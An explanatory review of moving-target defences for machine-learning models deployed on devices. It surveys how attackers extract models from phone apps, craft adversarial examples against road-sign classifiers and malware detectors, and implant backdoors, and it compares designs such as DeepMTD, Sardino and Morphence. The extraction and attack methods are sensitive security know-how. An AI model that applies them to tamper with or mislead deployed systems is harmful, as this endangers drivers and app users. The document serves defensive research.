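# Moving-target defences for deployed machine learning models through on-device model updating

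## What does it mean to make a deployed model a moving target?

A moving-target defence keeps changing a machine learning model after its release, so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. The idea comes from computer security, where defenders have long varied network addresses, memory layouts and operating systems for the same reason. It matters most for deployed models, meaning trained models stored and run on devices outside their maker's control, such as phones, cars, cameras and sensors. Anyone can buy such a device, extract the model and search it for weaknesses in private. Makers usually ship the same model to every customer, so a weakness found on one device is present on all of them.

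### A road-sign classifier and how it goes wrong

The example here is a car camera that recognises road signs. Software crops the sign out of the picture and passes the crop to a classifier, a model that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes: stop, give way, speed limit 50 and so on. The classifier is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and the numbers it multiplies by and adds, of which there may be millions, are called its weights. During training, the maker runs thousands of labelled photographs through the classifier and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs match the labels.

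The maker then packs the result into a file for the car. According to *SoK*, a review of AI on mobile devices (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), such a file holds the structure of the network, the trained weights, the format of inputs and outputs, and extras such as the list of labels. Makers often shrink the file, for instance by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of the 32 used in training, which is called quantization. Running the model in the car keeps the pictures private, avoids network delays and works even in a tunnel. The practice has spread beyond small classifiers, and Google now offers versions of its Gemma 4 language models for phones.

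An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. For a classifier *f* and a photograph *x* of a stop sign with correct label *y*, the attacker looks for a change *δ* such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*, while keeping the size of *δ* below a limit *ε*, set low enough that a person would notice little or nothing. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, such as "speed limit 80". On a real road, the attacker would have to use stickers or paint, and the change would have to still work at different distances and angles and in different weather, which is harder than altering pixels in a file.

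The difficulty of the search depends on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can compute the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would raise the model's error. The attacker shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error, recomputes the gradient and repeats, trimming the total change back whenever it exceeds *ε*. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the internals. The attacker may send the model many slightly different images and use its answers to work out how to change the pixels. Alternatively, the attacker may train or download a surrogate model to stand in for the target, run a white-box attack on the surrogate, and hope that the altered image also fools the target.

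An attack built on one model often carries over to another to some extent, because networks trained for the same task tend to share some of their errors. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples built on one model that also mislead another. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a study of model stealing, uses it as one measure of how good a stolen copy is. It is just as useful for judging a moving-target defence. Once a maker replaces the model in the car, the attacker's copy of the old model becomes a surrogate for the new one, and a lower transfer rate between the two means the replacement achieved more.

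### How easily attackers get a copy

Model extraction means obtaining a copy of a deployed model from its files, its memory or its answers. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of model extraction by Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), sorts the methods by where the attacker gets in. The attacker can unpack the app and look for the model file, or run the app and read the model out of memory. The attacker can also use side channels, since power draw, electromagnetic emissions and memory traffic all carry traces of the computation. If all else fails, the attacker can query the model and train an imitation on the answers. In the survey's worked example, an attacker tries all of these in turn on a health app, while the defender counters with encryption, secure hardware, shuffled memory traffic and misleading outputs.

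Few app makers put up that much resistance. Nayan and colleagues report that a 2019 tool, DL Sniffer, extracted 211 models from 16,500 Google Play apps, and that only 19.2% of the models were encrypted. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020, published at USENIX Security 2021), Sun, Sun and colleagues searched 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) left their models unencrypted, so anyone could steal one by downloading the app and unzipping it. Protection varied widely by store, from only 26% of the Google Play apps to 66% of those from 360 Mobile Assistant, a Chinese store that supplied more than three quarters of the sample.

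Encryption gives a model on a phone only limited protection, because the phone has to decrypt the model before running it. Sun and colleagues exploited this with Frida, a tool that inserts code into a running app. They copied large blocks of memory as the app released them, and in most of the successful extractions, those blocks contained the decrypted model. The paper reports extracting models from 66% of the protected apps, but that figure doesn't cover all the apps the team tried. Of 82 apps, the team got the machine-learning feature to run in 29 and extracted models from 18, which is 62% of the 29. Many of the rest were loan or banking apps that required a local phone number or bank account, so their protection went untested. Because app makers buy models from the same few suppliers, the 18 extractions exposed 347 apps.

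Encryption does stop some attackers. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in a pilot that the same memory method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models, either because the copy lacked information needed to run it or because the app used an unfamiliar decryption routine. Their own tool, which also traces the app's function calls, still succeeded on 327 of 403 Google Play apps (81.14%). In each of these, it extracted the model, altered its weights to embed a watermark (a hidden mark of ownership) and rebuilt the app around the altered version.

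For some purposes, an attacker doesn't need a copy of the model. In *DeMistify*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024) started from 427,471 free Google Play apps, as ranked by installs in September 2021, and narrowed them to 1,511 with working on-device machine learning. Their tool finds the functions through which an app calls its model, works out the order and arguments of the calls, and writes a script that makes those calls with inputs of the attacker's choosing. Encryption and licence checks do little to stop this, because the app itself decrypts the model and passes the checks as usual. The team could reuse the models in 1,250 of the apps (82.73%), though this does not mean they obtained the weights. An attacker can then query a model without limit on their own phone, with no server to count the queries, which is all that a black-box attack requires.

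An attacker who has extracted a model file may still be unable to run a white-box attack on it. TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for phone models and the most common one, runs a model forwards but can't compute gradients, so earlier researchers used surrogate models instead. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, collected 244 TensorFlow Lite models from 173,905 Google Play apps published in 2021 and 2022 and tried to translate them into PyTorch, a research framework that does compute gradients. Existing converters translated 16 of them. The team then wrote a tool, REOM, that removes or rewrites phone-specific operations, for example by turning 8-bit weights back into floating-point numbers. REOM translated 226 of the models (92.6%), and in most cases the translated model's outputs differed from the original's by less than a thousandth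 of the output range.

The team next compared two attacks on nine image classifiers: a white-box attack built on the translated model, and an attack built on a surrogate (a similar public model, retrained for the task). The headline success rates were 89.03% for the white-box attack and 10.23% for the surrogate attack, even though the white-box attack's changes to the images were a hundred times smaller. Both figures come from a single classifier, trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, which was the easiest of the nine to mislead with tiny changes. With changes that small, the white-box attack misled a sign-language classifier less than 1% of the time. The comparison is fairer when both attacks can make the larger changes. The white-box attack then misled all nine classifiers on 96 to 100% of images, and the surrogate attack misled them on 2 to 41%. For targeted attacks, the white-box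 success rates were about 72 to 100%, and the surrogate rates were at most 11%.

That gap shows what a moving-target defence might gain. An attacker with a perfect copy of the running model is in the upper range. If the maker changes the model enough, the same attacker drops to something like the lower range. But 41% is still substantial. The surrogates in this experiment were also unrelated public models, and a retired version of the same product may well resemble its successor more closely.

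Compiling the model into machine code leaves no recognisable model file, which makes the model harder to extract but doesn't prevent extraction. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) combined ordinary reverse-engineering tools with a large language model that identifies what each piece of code computes. It recovered nearly identical models from 88 compiled programs. From eight more that used quantization, it recovered only approximations of the originals, with an average accuracy of 72%.

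The app samples with known dates in these studies stop at 2022, and app makers may have grown more careful since, but the reviews from 2026 do not suggest that the problem has gone away. Huang and colleagues' review of mobile AI still assumes that an attacker can extract a full model through reverse engineering or memory dumping, and judges the existing defences partial. It sorts them into four families: obfuscating the model, requiring authorisation to use it, running it in a trusted execution environment (a part of the processor that the rest of the phone cannot read), and watermarking it. Trusted execution would be the strongest of these if it were practical everywhere, but 54% of the machine-learning apps that Sun and colleagues found relied on the graphics processor for speed, and code inside the protected area could not easily use it.

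All four families aim to protect the copy or to prove who owns it. Very little of this literature deals with what happens after the copy has leaked and the attacker has begun to craft inputs. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 71 works published between 2019 and 2025. They found that about a quarter of the attack papers concerned theft of intellectual property, as did half of the defences. Roughly a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial attacks, which no defence paper addressed.

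### Borrowing from computer security

Moving-target defence assumes that the leak has already happened. The best-known instance is address space layout randomisation, which operating systems adopted in the early 2000s. Many attacks on software work by making a program jump to a known place in memory. If the system loads the program at a different random address each time, an address learned on one machine is useless on the next. Network defenders similarly change a server's address at intervals so that an attacker's map of the network goes out of date. Others rotate a service among different operating systems so that no single flaw keeps working. *Towards moving target defense for IoT malware detection* (Ryan, Kurlandski and Mathews, 2026) describes the general strategy as altering the attack surface continuously and unpredictably, which invalidates what the attacker has gathered and makes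 it harder to gather again.

Randomised memory layouts fail when an attacker can make the running program leak a single address, because the attacker can often calculate the rest from it. Changing a system therefore protects it only if an attacker needs longer to discover each new state than that state lasts.

Designers of such defences must choose what to change, how, and when. In the road-sign classifier, the obvious choice is the weights, but a designer could also vary the architecture, the image preprocessing, or the number of models that vote on each sign. The device might draw from a stock of ready-made models or create new ones, and in either case it needs a source of randomness that the attacker cannot predict. The renewal period determines when the change happens, and is measured as the time or number of queries between one model and its replacement. Ryan and colleagues compare designs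 that range from a new set of models for every camera frame to a new set when the car is charging.

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed requirements for military ciphers. One, now a general principle of security, is that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Another, less often quoted, is that the users must be able to change the key whenever they like. For the road-sign classifier, the general principle means assuming that the attacker knows the architecture, the training data, the program that produces new models, and every model already retired. The key is then the set of weights now in use, or the random numbers that produced them.

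The weights are an unusual sort of key. They have to be on the device for the classifier to run, and extraction studies show that devices protect them poorly. Each output also reveals a little about them. The most awkward difference from a cipher key is that a nearly correct guess is very useful. A surrogate that only resembles the current model yields adversarial examples that work some of the time, whereas a cipher key with one wrong digit decrypts nothing. A network with a million weights has an astronomical number of possible settings, but that number is almost useless as a measure of security, because two networks can differ in every weight and still fail on the same altered stop sign. A better measure is the transfer rate, which is the share of adversarial examples built on the attacker's models that also fool the model now running.

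### Fixed pools, refreshed models, and where a new model comes from

In machine learning, "moving-target defence" refers to two different approaches. A fixed-pool defence switches among a fixed set of models, while a refreshing defence creates new models during operation and discards the old ones. Ryan and colleagues call these "Naive MTD" and "Full MTD", and regard only the refreshing kind as robust enough to protect malware detectors on small networked devices.

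A little arithmetic shows what a fixed pool can and cannot do. Suppose the car holds *K* models and picks one at random for each sign. The attacker has copied one of them and built an adversarial example that always works on it. If examples transfer between the models at an average rate *T*, the attack succeeds with probability

1/*K* + (1 − 1/*K*) × *T*.

With ten models and a transfer rate of 0.3, figures chosen only for illustration, the formula gives 0.37. A hundred models would lower the result to about 0.31, and no number of models would bring it below 0.3. The formula also favours the defender by assuming that the attacker has only one copy. If all the models are in the same app package, an attacker who unpacks it has them all and can search for a single change to the sign that misleads every model.

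Switching may also be less frequent than the term suggests. Ryan and colleagues examined the settings of Stratdef, a fixed-pool design, and found that one configuration meant to defend against strong attackers would use the same model more than 98% of the time and a single alternative otherwise.

Refreshing does not lower *T* by itself. An adversarial example built on last week's model still succeeds against this week's at the transfer rate between the two. Refreshing does prevent the attacker from ever completing the collection, which is a sound reason to prefer it, but the size of the benefit still depends on how different the new models are.

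Few defences regenerate and replace models at runtime. Ryan and colleagues searched the literature on retraining models to defeat adversarial attacks and, among 122 papers of interest, identified four that do this: Morphence (2021), DeepMTD (2022), Sardino (2023) and MTDroid (2024). The 122 were not all moving-target defences, so the ratio shows only how unusual the approach is within a broader field. Three of the four classify images and one detects Android malware. DeepMTD and Sardino come from the same group and share their network designs, which narrows the evidence further. Both were built for road signs seen from vehicles, yet the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues does not include them among the defences it covers. This suggests that the people who study on-device security and the people who build these defences have hardly been reading each other's work.

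A device can get a replacement model in three ways. First, the maker can train a model and send it out through existing channels. Sun and colleagues noted that Google's Firebase and Apple's Core ML both let an app fetch a new model while it is running. They also found 109 apps that contained machine-learning libraries but no model, and so had to download one. Second, the device can generate a new model, for example by randomly perturbing the weights of a base model and retraining it. Third, the device can learn a new model from data it has collected, such as the signs it has passed.

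The choice determines who else receives the new model. An attacker who owns the same type of car gets the maker's update when everybody else does and can begin extracting the model at once. The tool built by Ren and colleagues needed 63 seconds on average to write a script for an app. Because the script calls the app's functions and never touches the model file, it would probably still work after an update that changed only the model. Sending every customer the same new model therefore makes the attacker repeat some work and may stop stickers already on the signs from working, but the attacker can soon have a perfect copy again.

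If each car runs a different model, either because the maker sends out different versions or because each car generates its own from its own random numbers, the model in the attacker's car is only a surrogate for the one in the victim's. Ryan and colleagues point out that when malware detectors vary between devices, breaking one does not break all the others. Variation between devices and variation over time are separate protections, and a design can have either without the other.

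### Attackers outside its reach

At best, a moving-target defence can stop an attacker who has full access to a device of their own, bought or captured, but controls only what appears in front of the camera on the victim's device. An attacker who already controls the victim's device is out of scope, because they can read each new model as it arrives, switch off the replacements, or bypass the classifier and report any sign they please. In a traffic-sign recognition example from Huang and colleagues, the attacker extracts the model, implants a backdoor (a hidden response to a chosen trigger), reassembles the system and then places the trigger on real signs. Varying the genuine model does not help if the victim's car is running the altered system.

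Changing the model also does little for a maker whose main worry is theft. Sun and colleagues cite licence fees of $50,000 to $200,000 a year for one supplier's face-recognition software, and a competitor who wants to avoid paying them can use a stolen copy of last month's version. An outsider who tampers with an update on its way to the victim's car is in scope, however, because updating creates the opportunity for that attack.

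## How do devices produce and rotate new models?

The simplest way to produce a new model is to retrain the same network from a different random starting point. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that adversarial examples built on one version of a malware detector still work on a version retrained this way. Most designs therefore run several new models at once and compare their answers. They differ in how the device gets the models, which models' answers count and what triggers a replacement.

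### Fork models

*Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) proposed a design called fMTD, in which each car makes its own models after leaving the factory. *DeepMTD* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2021) tested the same design under a new name against more attacks.

The car needs two things from the factory: a base model and the data that trained it. From these it makes a set of fork models, each a randomly disturbed and retrained copy of the base model. The software goes through the base model's weights one matrix at a time. To every number in a matrix *M* it adds an independent random number, drawn uniformly from the range

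[*w* · min(*M*), *w* · max(*M*)],

where min(*M*) and max(*M*) are the smallest and largest weights in the matrix, and *w* sets the strength of the disturbance. If the weights run from −0.5 to 0.4, for example, *w* = 0.2 shifts each of them by something between −0.1 and +0.08.

The disturbance can reduce the network's accuracy, so the car retrains it on the original data. After each pass through the data (an epoch), the software checks the accuracy on images held back from training. It stops when the accuracy has not risen for five epochs, and keeps the best version. A disturbed copy learns faster than a network trained from scratch. A road-sign model needed 12 or 13 epochs instead of 22, and a model for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, needed as few as 11 instead of 44. However, a copy that starts close to the base model is more likely to share its errors.

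When the camera finds a sign, the software passes the picture to all the fork models (3 to 20 in the experiments). If the share of models giving the most common answer is below a threshold *T*, the system raises an alarm. With *T* = 1, a single differing answer triggers the alarm. In autonomous mode, the system accepts the most common answer even after an alarm. In the other mode, a person classifies any sign that caused an alarm.

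The evidence for voting comes from an experiment in which the team trained 20 new models for each of three image collections and gave them adversarial examples built using the base model. The 20 models disagreed on 51% of the examples, which is enough to raise an alarm. They all agreed on the other 49%, and their shared answer was correct in 99.5% of those cases. Misled models also tended to give various wrong answers instead of the one the attacker wanted, which makes it harder for them to outvote the rest.

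Song and colleagues tested the full system on MNIST handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and German road signs. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change to an image that produces a chosen wrong label. With 20 fork models and *w* = 0.3, the system raised an alarm for 90% of the adversarial examples on digits, 84.4% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on road signs. Without human help, the successful defence rate reached 98% on CIFAR-10 at *w* = 0.3 and 98% on road signs at *w* = 0.5. It was lower on digits, where the attack made much larger changes, but rose to nearly 100% when the team trained all the models from scratch. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 97% for road signs and improved for CIFAR-10, since the vote corrects some of the individual models' mistakes.

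The main drawback is false alarms. With *T* = 1, more than 20% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs set off the alarm, because the base model gets a fifth of them wrong and its copies disagree about the hard ones. Lowering *T* to 0.6 cut false alarms to between 5% and 10%, but a less sensitive alarm also misses more attacks. Adding models or disturbing them more strongly improves detection but causes more false alarms. This trade-off is less severe on road signs, where the models are more accurate. With *w* = 0.3 and a person classifying the flagged signs, the successful defence rate was 98.9% at a false-alarm rate of about 2%. At that rate, if the system classified each sign once, a driver who passed 200 signs would have to check about four of them unnecessarily.

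These results are good, but the test was fairly gentle. All of the adversarial examples were aimed at the base model, which no longer makes the decisions once the fork models take over. The results therefore show how poorly an attack on the old model survives retraining, but are little evidence of how hard the fork models are to mislead. The team also ran the attack at its weakest setting, which produces changes that only just mislead the base model, and their measurements on CIFAR-10 show that larger changes carry over to a new model more often. The images also varied little, because the targeted examples started from one clean picture per class. In further tests, attackers who made their own fork models did considerably better.

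### Generating weights from random numbers

Retraining 20 fork models took 45 minutes on the team's test computer, so a car would have to do it while parked or charging. *Sardino*, by Song, Yan and colleagues, can replace the models while the car is moving. It uses a weight generator, a network that turns random numbers into the weights of a working classifier. The maker trains the generator once, and the car can then produce a new classifier in about a tenth of a millisecond without storing any training data.

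The generator starts with 256 random numbers. An encoder turns these into three short codes, one for each layer of the classifier, and a separate small network turns each code into the weights of that layer. New random numbers produce a different classifier. Training the generator is the hard part, because its classifiers must be accurate, differ from one another and resist adversarial examples. Song and colleagues define a loss, a quantity that training is meant to reduce, for each requirement.

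The accuracy loss, *J*₁, is the usual measure of classification error. On its own, it would allow the generator to ignore the random numbers and produce the same good classifier every time. The diversity loss works against that:

*J*₂ = exp(−Var(*θ*)),

where Var(*θ*) is the average variance of the weights *θ* across a batch of generated classifiers. The more the weights vary, the closer *J*₂ gets to zero. The exponential is there because variance has no upper limit, and training that simply maximised it might never settle.

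The adversarial loss belongs to a second network, the attack network, which turns random numbers into a change *δ* to a training image. Its loss is

*J*₃ = *s*(correct) − *s*(best wrong) + ‖*δ*‖,

where *s*(correct) is the classifier's score for the correct label of the altered image, *s*(best wrong) is its highest score for any other label, and ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change. *J*₃ is low when a small change gives a wrong label the higher score. The two networks train together. The attack network tries to reduce *J*₃, while the generator tries to reduce *J*₁ + *J*₂, with the attack network's altered images included in the training. The authors preferred this to training on standard attacks, because a model trained on a particular attack usually resists only that one.

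On the road, the car generates up to 100 classifiers for each camera frame, as many as time allows. It classifies the sign by a vote among them, then discards them. If too few agree, a person does it instead. In a test on German road signs, 100,000 of these classifiers ranged in accuracy from 94.6% to 96.9%, compared with 96.6% for a conventionally trained network.

To test the defence, the team assumed an attacker who has the training data, trains a surrogate model and builds adversarial examples on it. At a false-alarm rate of about 2%, the successful defence rates were:

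- 96.3% against the fast gradient sign method, which takes one large step along the gradient
- 97.5% against the Carlini–Wagner attack
- 91.5% against a universal perturbation, a single pattern meant to work on any image
- 88.2% against an adversarial patch, which covers part of the image like a sticker.

For comparison, the team tried adversarial training, in which a single model learns from correctly labelled adversarial examples. Its rates against the same attacks were 35.7%, 25%, 85% and 68%.

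The results for the universal pattern and the patch are less impressive than they look. The pattern misled the attacker's own surrogate on only 45% of images, and the patch on 33.1%, so most of these attacks would probably have failed even without the defence. All four rates also include flagged images as successful defences, on the assumption that a person then labels them correctly. That would be hard for a driver when the system handles up to 30 frames a second. The team's live tests on roads in Singapore measured whether the system kept up with the camera, and did not include adversarial examples.

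*J*₂ may not reward the right thing, since classifiers with very different weights can make the same mistakes. The generated classifiers outperformed retrained ones in the same tests, which is better evidence of useful variety.

Replacing the classifiers at every frame leaves no time to check them. Testing a set of 100 on 4,410 images takes 7.2 seconds, so a manufacturer that wants to check every set has to replace them less often. To support accident investigations, the car only has to store the random numbers, which take up about 5.5 megabytes an hour. The generator can use them to recreate the classifiers that were in use at any moment.

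The vote can also catch objects that aren't traffic signs. In an example from the Sardino paper, a single classifier labels a picture of a pizza as a roundabout sign with 99.1% confidence. Varied classifiers are more likely to disagree about the pizza. In tests on 500 objects that a sign detector had picked out by mistake, such as mailboxes and shop signs, Sardino recognised the mistakes much more reliably than a check on one model's confidence did.

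### Letting the most confident model answer

*Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) relies on that kind of confidence. Like DeepMTD, it begins by perturbing a base model's weights, but it differs at almost every later step. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) changed how the system chooses which model answers.

The noise comes from a Laplace distribution centred on zero. A random change *z* has the probability density

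(1/2*λ*) · exp(−|*z*|/*λ*),

so most weights change little and a few change a lot. The scale *λ* was 0.1 for digits and 0.05 for CIFAR-10. If retraining fails to bring a model's accuracy back to within a set margin of the base model's, the software starts again with a smaller *λ*.

Each model in the pool then retrains on its own version of the data, with the images shifted, rotated or otherwise transformed. Without these transformations, the models would tend to drift back towards the same solution. For the fast gradient sign method, the transformations modestly reduced the average transfer rate between models in the pool, from 0.88 to 0.80 on digits and from 0.95 to 0.86 on CIFAR-10.

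Some of the models also receive adversarial training, which makes a model more robust but less accurate on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, it cut a single model's accuracy from 83.63% to 75.37%. Amich and Eshete therefore adversarially trained only some of the ten models in each pool, five for digits and eight or nine for CIFAR-10, and let the most confident model answer each query. They hoped that the models without this training would be most confident about ordinary images, and the adversarially trained ones about altered images.

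Amich and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, unhardened models answered 91% of the ordinary queries, as intended. Hardened models were meant to answer the altered queries, but they answered only 42% of those altered with the fast gradient sign method and almost none of those altered with projected gradient descent, the step-by-step white-box attack.

Morphence-2.0 puts a detector in front of the pool of models. The detector measures how far an image lies from the training data, adjusting for how much the data vary in each direction. Images beyond a threshold go to the hardened models and the rest go to the others. The system then returns the prediction of the most confident model in the chosen group. The threshold is a percentile of the distances measured for ordinary images. At the 95th percentile, only 44% of the projected-gradient attack images went to the hardened models. At the 90th,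 all of them did, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 83.34% to 79.44%. The detector is a weak point because it apparently stays the same when the pool changes.

The table gives each system's accuracy in per cent. The CIFAR-10 figures are for pools with nine hardened models, and Morphence-2.0 uses the 95th percentile throughout. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the answers to many queries.

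| Images and attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Morphence | Morphence-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no attack | 99.72 | 97.17 | 99.04 | 99.58 |
| Digits, fast gradient sign | 9.98 | 42.38 | 71.43 | 86.48 |
| Digits, projected gradient | 0.3 | 4.14 | 58.02 | 94.08 |
| Digits, Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 0 | 97.75 | 92.28 |
| Digits, SPSA | 29.04 | 59.43 | 97.77 | 98.07 |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 83.63 | 75.37 | 82.65 | 83.34 |
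| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign | 19.98 | 36.62 | 38.78 | 46.82 |
| CIFAR-10, projected gradient | 10.13 | 14.47 | 10.28 | 28.19 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 1.25 | 1.34 | 40.91 | 45.08 |
| CIFAR-10, SPSA | 38.96 | 59.08 | 62.83 | 70.06 |

As with DeepMTD, the white-box attacks were built on the base model. Only SPSA queried the pool itself.

These figures mix the effect of changing the model with the effect of adversarial training. Tests on pools of four models with no hardened members isolate the first effect. On digits, accuracy rose from 0% to about 91% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, but only from 10% to about 18% under the fast gradient sign method. Changing the model helps much more against an attack that makes the smallest possible change to the image than against a cruder one that pushes the image well past the decision boundary. The high Carlini–Wagner figures for DeepMTD and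 Sardino therefore may not indicate similar protection against cruder attacks.

In another experiment, the team tested whether replacing the pool stops existing attacks. They built SPSA examples by querying the first pool, then tried the successful ones on four later pools. About 87% of them failed on digits, but only about 21% failed on CIFAR-10.

The replacement happens after a fixed number of queries, *Q*, which was 1,000 in the experiments. The device prepares new pools in the background and stores them until it needs them. If it has *K* pools in store, takes time *t* to answer a query and time *B* to build a pool, the store lasts as long as

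*K* · *Q* · *t* > *B*.

*Q* would have to be more than 9,000 if the device had four pools in store, took a tenth of a second per query and needed an hour to build a pool. These numbers are only an illustration, and the experiments did not test the condition because the team built all five pools in advance. Ryan and colleagues point out that an attacker who floods the device with queries might use up the stored pools while leaving little computing time to build more. The device could keep using the old pool until a new one is ready, but the attacker would then have delayed the change.

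### Retraining a malware detector on new samples

DeepMTD, Sardino and Morphence all use the original model's training data. *MTDroid* (2024) describes an Android malware detector that also learns from the apps it encounters. To turn malware into an adversarial example, an attacker might add harmless instructions or change the order in which its parts run. The attacker can't make tiny changes throughout the program, as they could with an image of a road sign, because it still has to run and do its damage.

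According to Ryan and colleagues, MTDroid starts with seven detectors of different kinds, including a decision tree, a support vector machine and several neural networks. Each learns from its own subset of the data. The system creates variants of these detectors, selects the best combination in two stages and discards the rest. The selected detectors then vote on each app. After a certain number of queries, or too many failures, the system adds newly arrived apps to its data, assigns new subsets and retrains all seven basic detectors in the background.

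Using different kinds of model should reduce the errors they share. New samples help a detector keep up with malware that appeared after the maker trained it, but an attacker can also use those samples to influence the next model. MTDroid reports better resistance than earlier methods to a wide range of attacks on three collections of apps.

### Choosing from a fixed pool

A fixed-pool defence changes only which model answers, so the designer's main decision is how often to use each one. MTDeep, by Sengupta and colleagues (2019), treats this decision as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other responds to it. The defender sets the probability of using each model, and the attacker then picks the attack that works best against that mix. The defender looks for the mix against which the attacker's best attack gains the least.

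Suppose a defender has two models and an attacker has two attacks, with invented success rates. Attack A always misleads model 1 and misleads model 2 20% of the time. Attack B always misleads model 2 and misleads model 1 40% of the time. If the defender uses model 1 with probability *q*, attack A succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.8*q* and attack B with probability 1 − 0.6*q*. The attacker will choose the attack more likely to succeed, so the defender does best when the two probabilities are equal, at *q* ≈ 0.57. Either attack then succeeds about 66% of the time. The attacker's better option would succeed 70% of the time against an even split between the models, and 100% of the time against a single fixed model.

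In this example, most of the benefit comes from having two models that fail differently, and choosing the probabilities carefully adds only four points. MTDeep's version of the game is Bayesian because the defender does not know whether an input comes from an attacker or an ordinary user, so the mix of models must also preserve accuracy on ordinary inputs. Tahayori, Saad and colleagues, in *HybridMTD*, criticise MTDeep for having a pool of only three networks and report that it raised accuracy on adversarial digits from 0% to 23.8%.

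EI-MTD, by Qian and colleagues (2020), applies the same kind of game to small devices. A large, accurate "teacher" network in the cloud trains several small "student" networks to imitate it, with an extra training term to keep the students from becoming too similar. The device then switches among the students. Amich and Eshete object that adversarial training lowers the teacher's ordinary accuracy and that all the students inherit this lower accuracy, so they hardened only some of the models in Morphence's pool.

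*StratDef* (Rashid and Such, 2022) includes a procedure for selecting models. The system detects malware on Android and Windows from lists of features that are each present or absent in a program. The designer first collects candidate models, such as decision trees, random forests, support vector machines and neural networks, some with defences of their own, and then chooses a varied group suited to the expected attacker. When a program arrives, StratDef picks one model from the group at random, with probabilities that are equal, set by a Stackelberg game, or based on a ranking of the models' performance. Rashid and Such report that this raised accuracy by more than 50% in the hardest conditions. In most of their tests, the attacker had the training data but did not know which models were in the group, an assumption that favours the defender more than Kerckhoffs's principle allows.

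Ryan and colleagues found that StratDef would use a single model more than 98% of the time in one configuration for strong attackers. This case matters because StratDef assumes the strongest attacker whenever the designer has no better information. The calculation may still be correct, because if one model does better than the others against every expected attack, the best mix on paper uses that model almost always. But the calculation leaves out what the attacker can learn from a model that rarely changes. Rashid and Such later attacked several recent moving-target defences in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, and evaded some of them more than 90% of the time.

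HybridMTD, a 2025 design, has a pool of ten neural networks of different types and sizes. For each input, it draws four at random, from 210 possible combinations, and takes their most common answer, breaking ties at random. Tahayori and colleagues compared it with a single network and with one network chosen at random from the pool. The largest gain on images of digits was against an attack that alters only the most influential pixels. Under that attack, accuracy was 0.26% for the single network, 74.63% for the random choice and 94.93% for the vote of four.

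HybridMTD reached 98.69% accuracy on digits under the fast gradient sign method, but the undefended network reached 98.16%, so the attack had done hardly any harm. On the task of classifying Twitter messages as positive, negative or neutral, the same attack left HybridMTD with an accuracy of 22.18%. According to the paper, adversarial messages built on a few of the networks also misled most of the others, so choosing a network at random couldn't help much.

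The 210 possible draws give less protection than the number suggests. In the white-box tests, the attacker knows all ten networks but builds an example to mislead only four. Suppose the example always pushes those four towards the same wrong answer and never affects the other six. The attack wins if at least three of its targets are in the draw, which happens in 25 of the 210 cases. Exactly two are in the draw in 90 cases, and the attack wins half of the resulting ties. It therefore succeeds in 70 cases, or one in three, compared with 40% if the system had picked a single network. Voting does better than this when the misled networks give different wrong answers, which may be why the measured gain on digits was larger. But an attacker who knows all ten networks has no reason to target only four, and the paper leaves such stronger attackers to future work.

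### Power grids and language models

The idea has recently spread beyond images and malware. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) describes a pool of neural networks that look for falsified measurements in electricity grid data. An attacker who knows the detector can shape the false measurements to get past it, so the operator periodically updates the pool. This appears to be another refreshing defence, besides the four Ryan and colleagues found.

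*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers changing a large language model's weights for a different purpose, which is to stop a thief from fitting together weights copied at different times. The server transforms the weights at intervals in a way that leaves the model's outputs exactly the same. The paper shows that the thief can undo the transformation by putting the weights into a standard order, and a test on one layer of a small Qwen model confirmed that using the recovered weights takes little computation. Even if the thief could not reverse it, the scheme would do nothing against adversarial examples, because they would all still work on a model with the same outputs.

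### The designs side by side

The results in the last column come from different attacks, datasets and measures, so they do not rank the designs.

| Design | Task | Source of the models | Whose answer counts | When the models change | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMTD, Song and colleagues | Images, including road signs | Disturbed and retrained copies of a base model | Majority of up to 20, or a person after an alarm | When the device is idle or charging | 98% successful defence on CIFAR-10 and road signs |
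| Sardino, Song and colleagues | Road signs | Weight generator | Majority of up to 100, or a person after an alarm | Every camera frame | 88.2–97.5% successful defence at about 2% false alarms |
| Morphence-2.0, Amich and colleagues | Images | Disturbed copies retrained on transformed data, some of them hardened | Most confident model in the group the detector picks | After 1,000 queries in the tests | 86–98% accuracy under attack on digits, 28–70% on CIFAR-10 |
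| *MTDroid* | Android malware | Seven kinds of detector, retrained with new samples | Majority of selected detectors | After a number of queries or too many failures | Better than earlier methods on three datasets |
| MTDeep, Sengupta and colleagues | Images | Fixed pool of three networks | One model, chosen by a game | Never | Accuracy on adversarial digits up from 0% to 23.8% |
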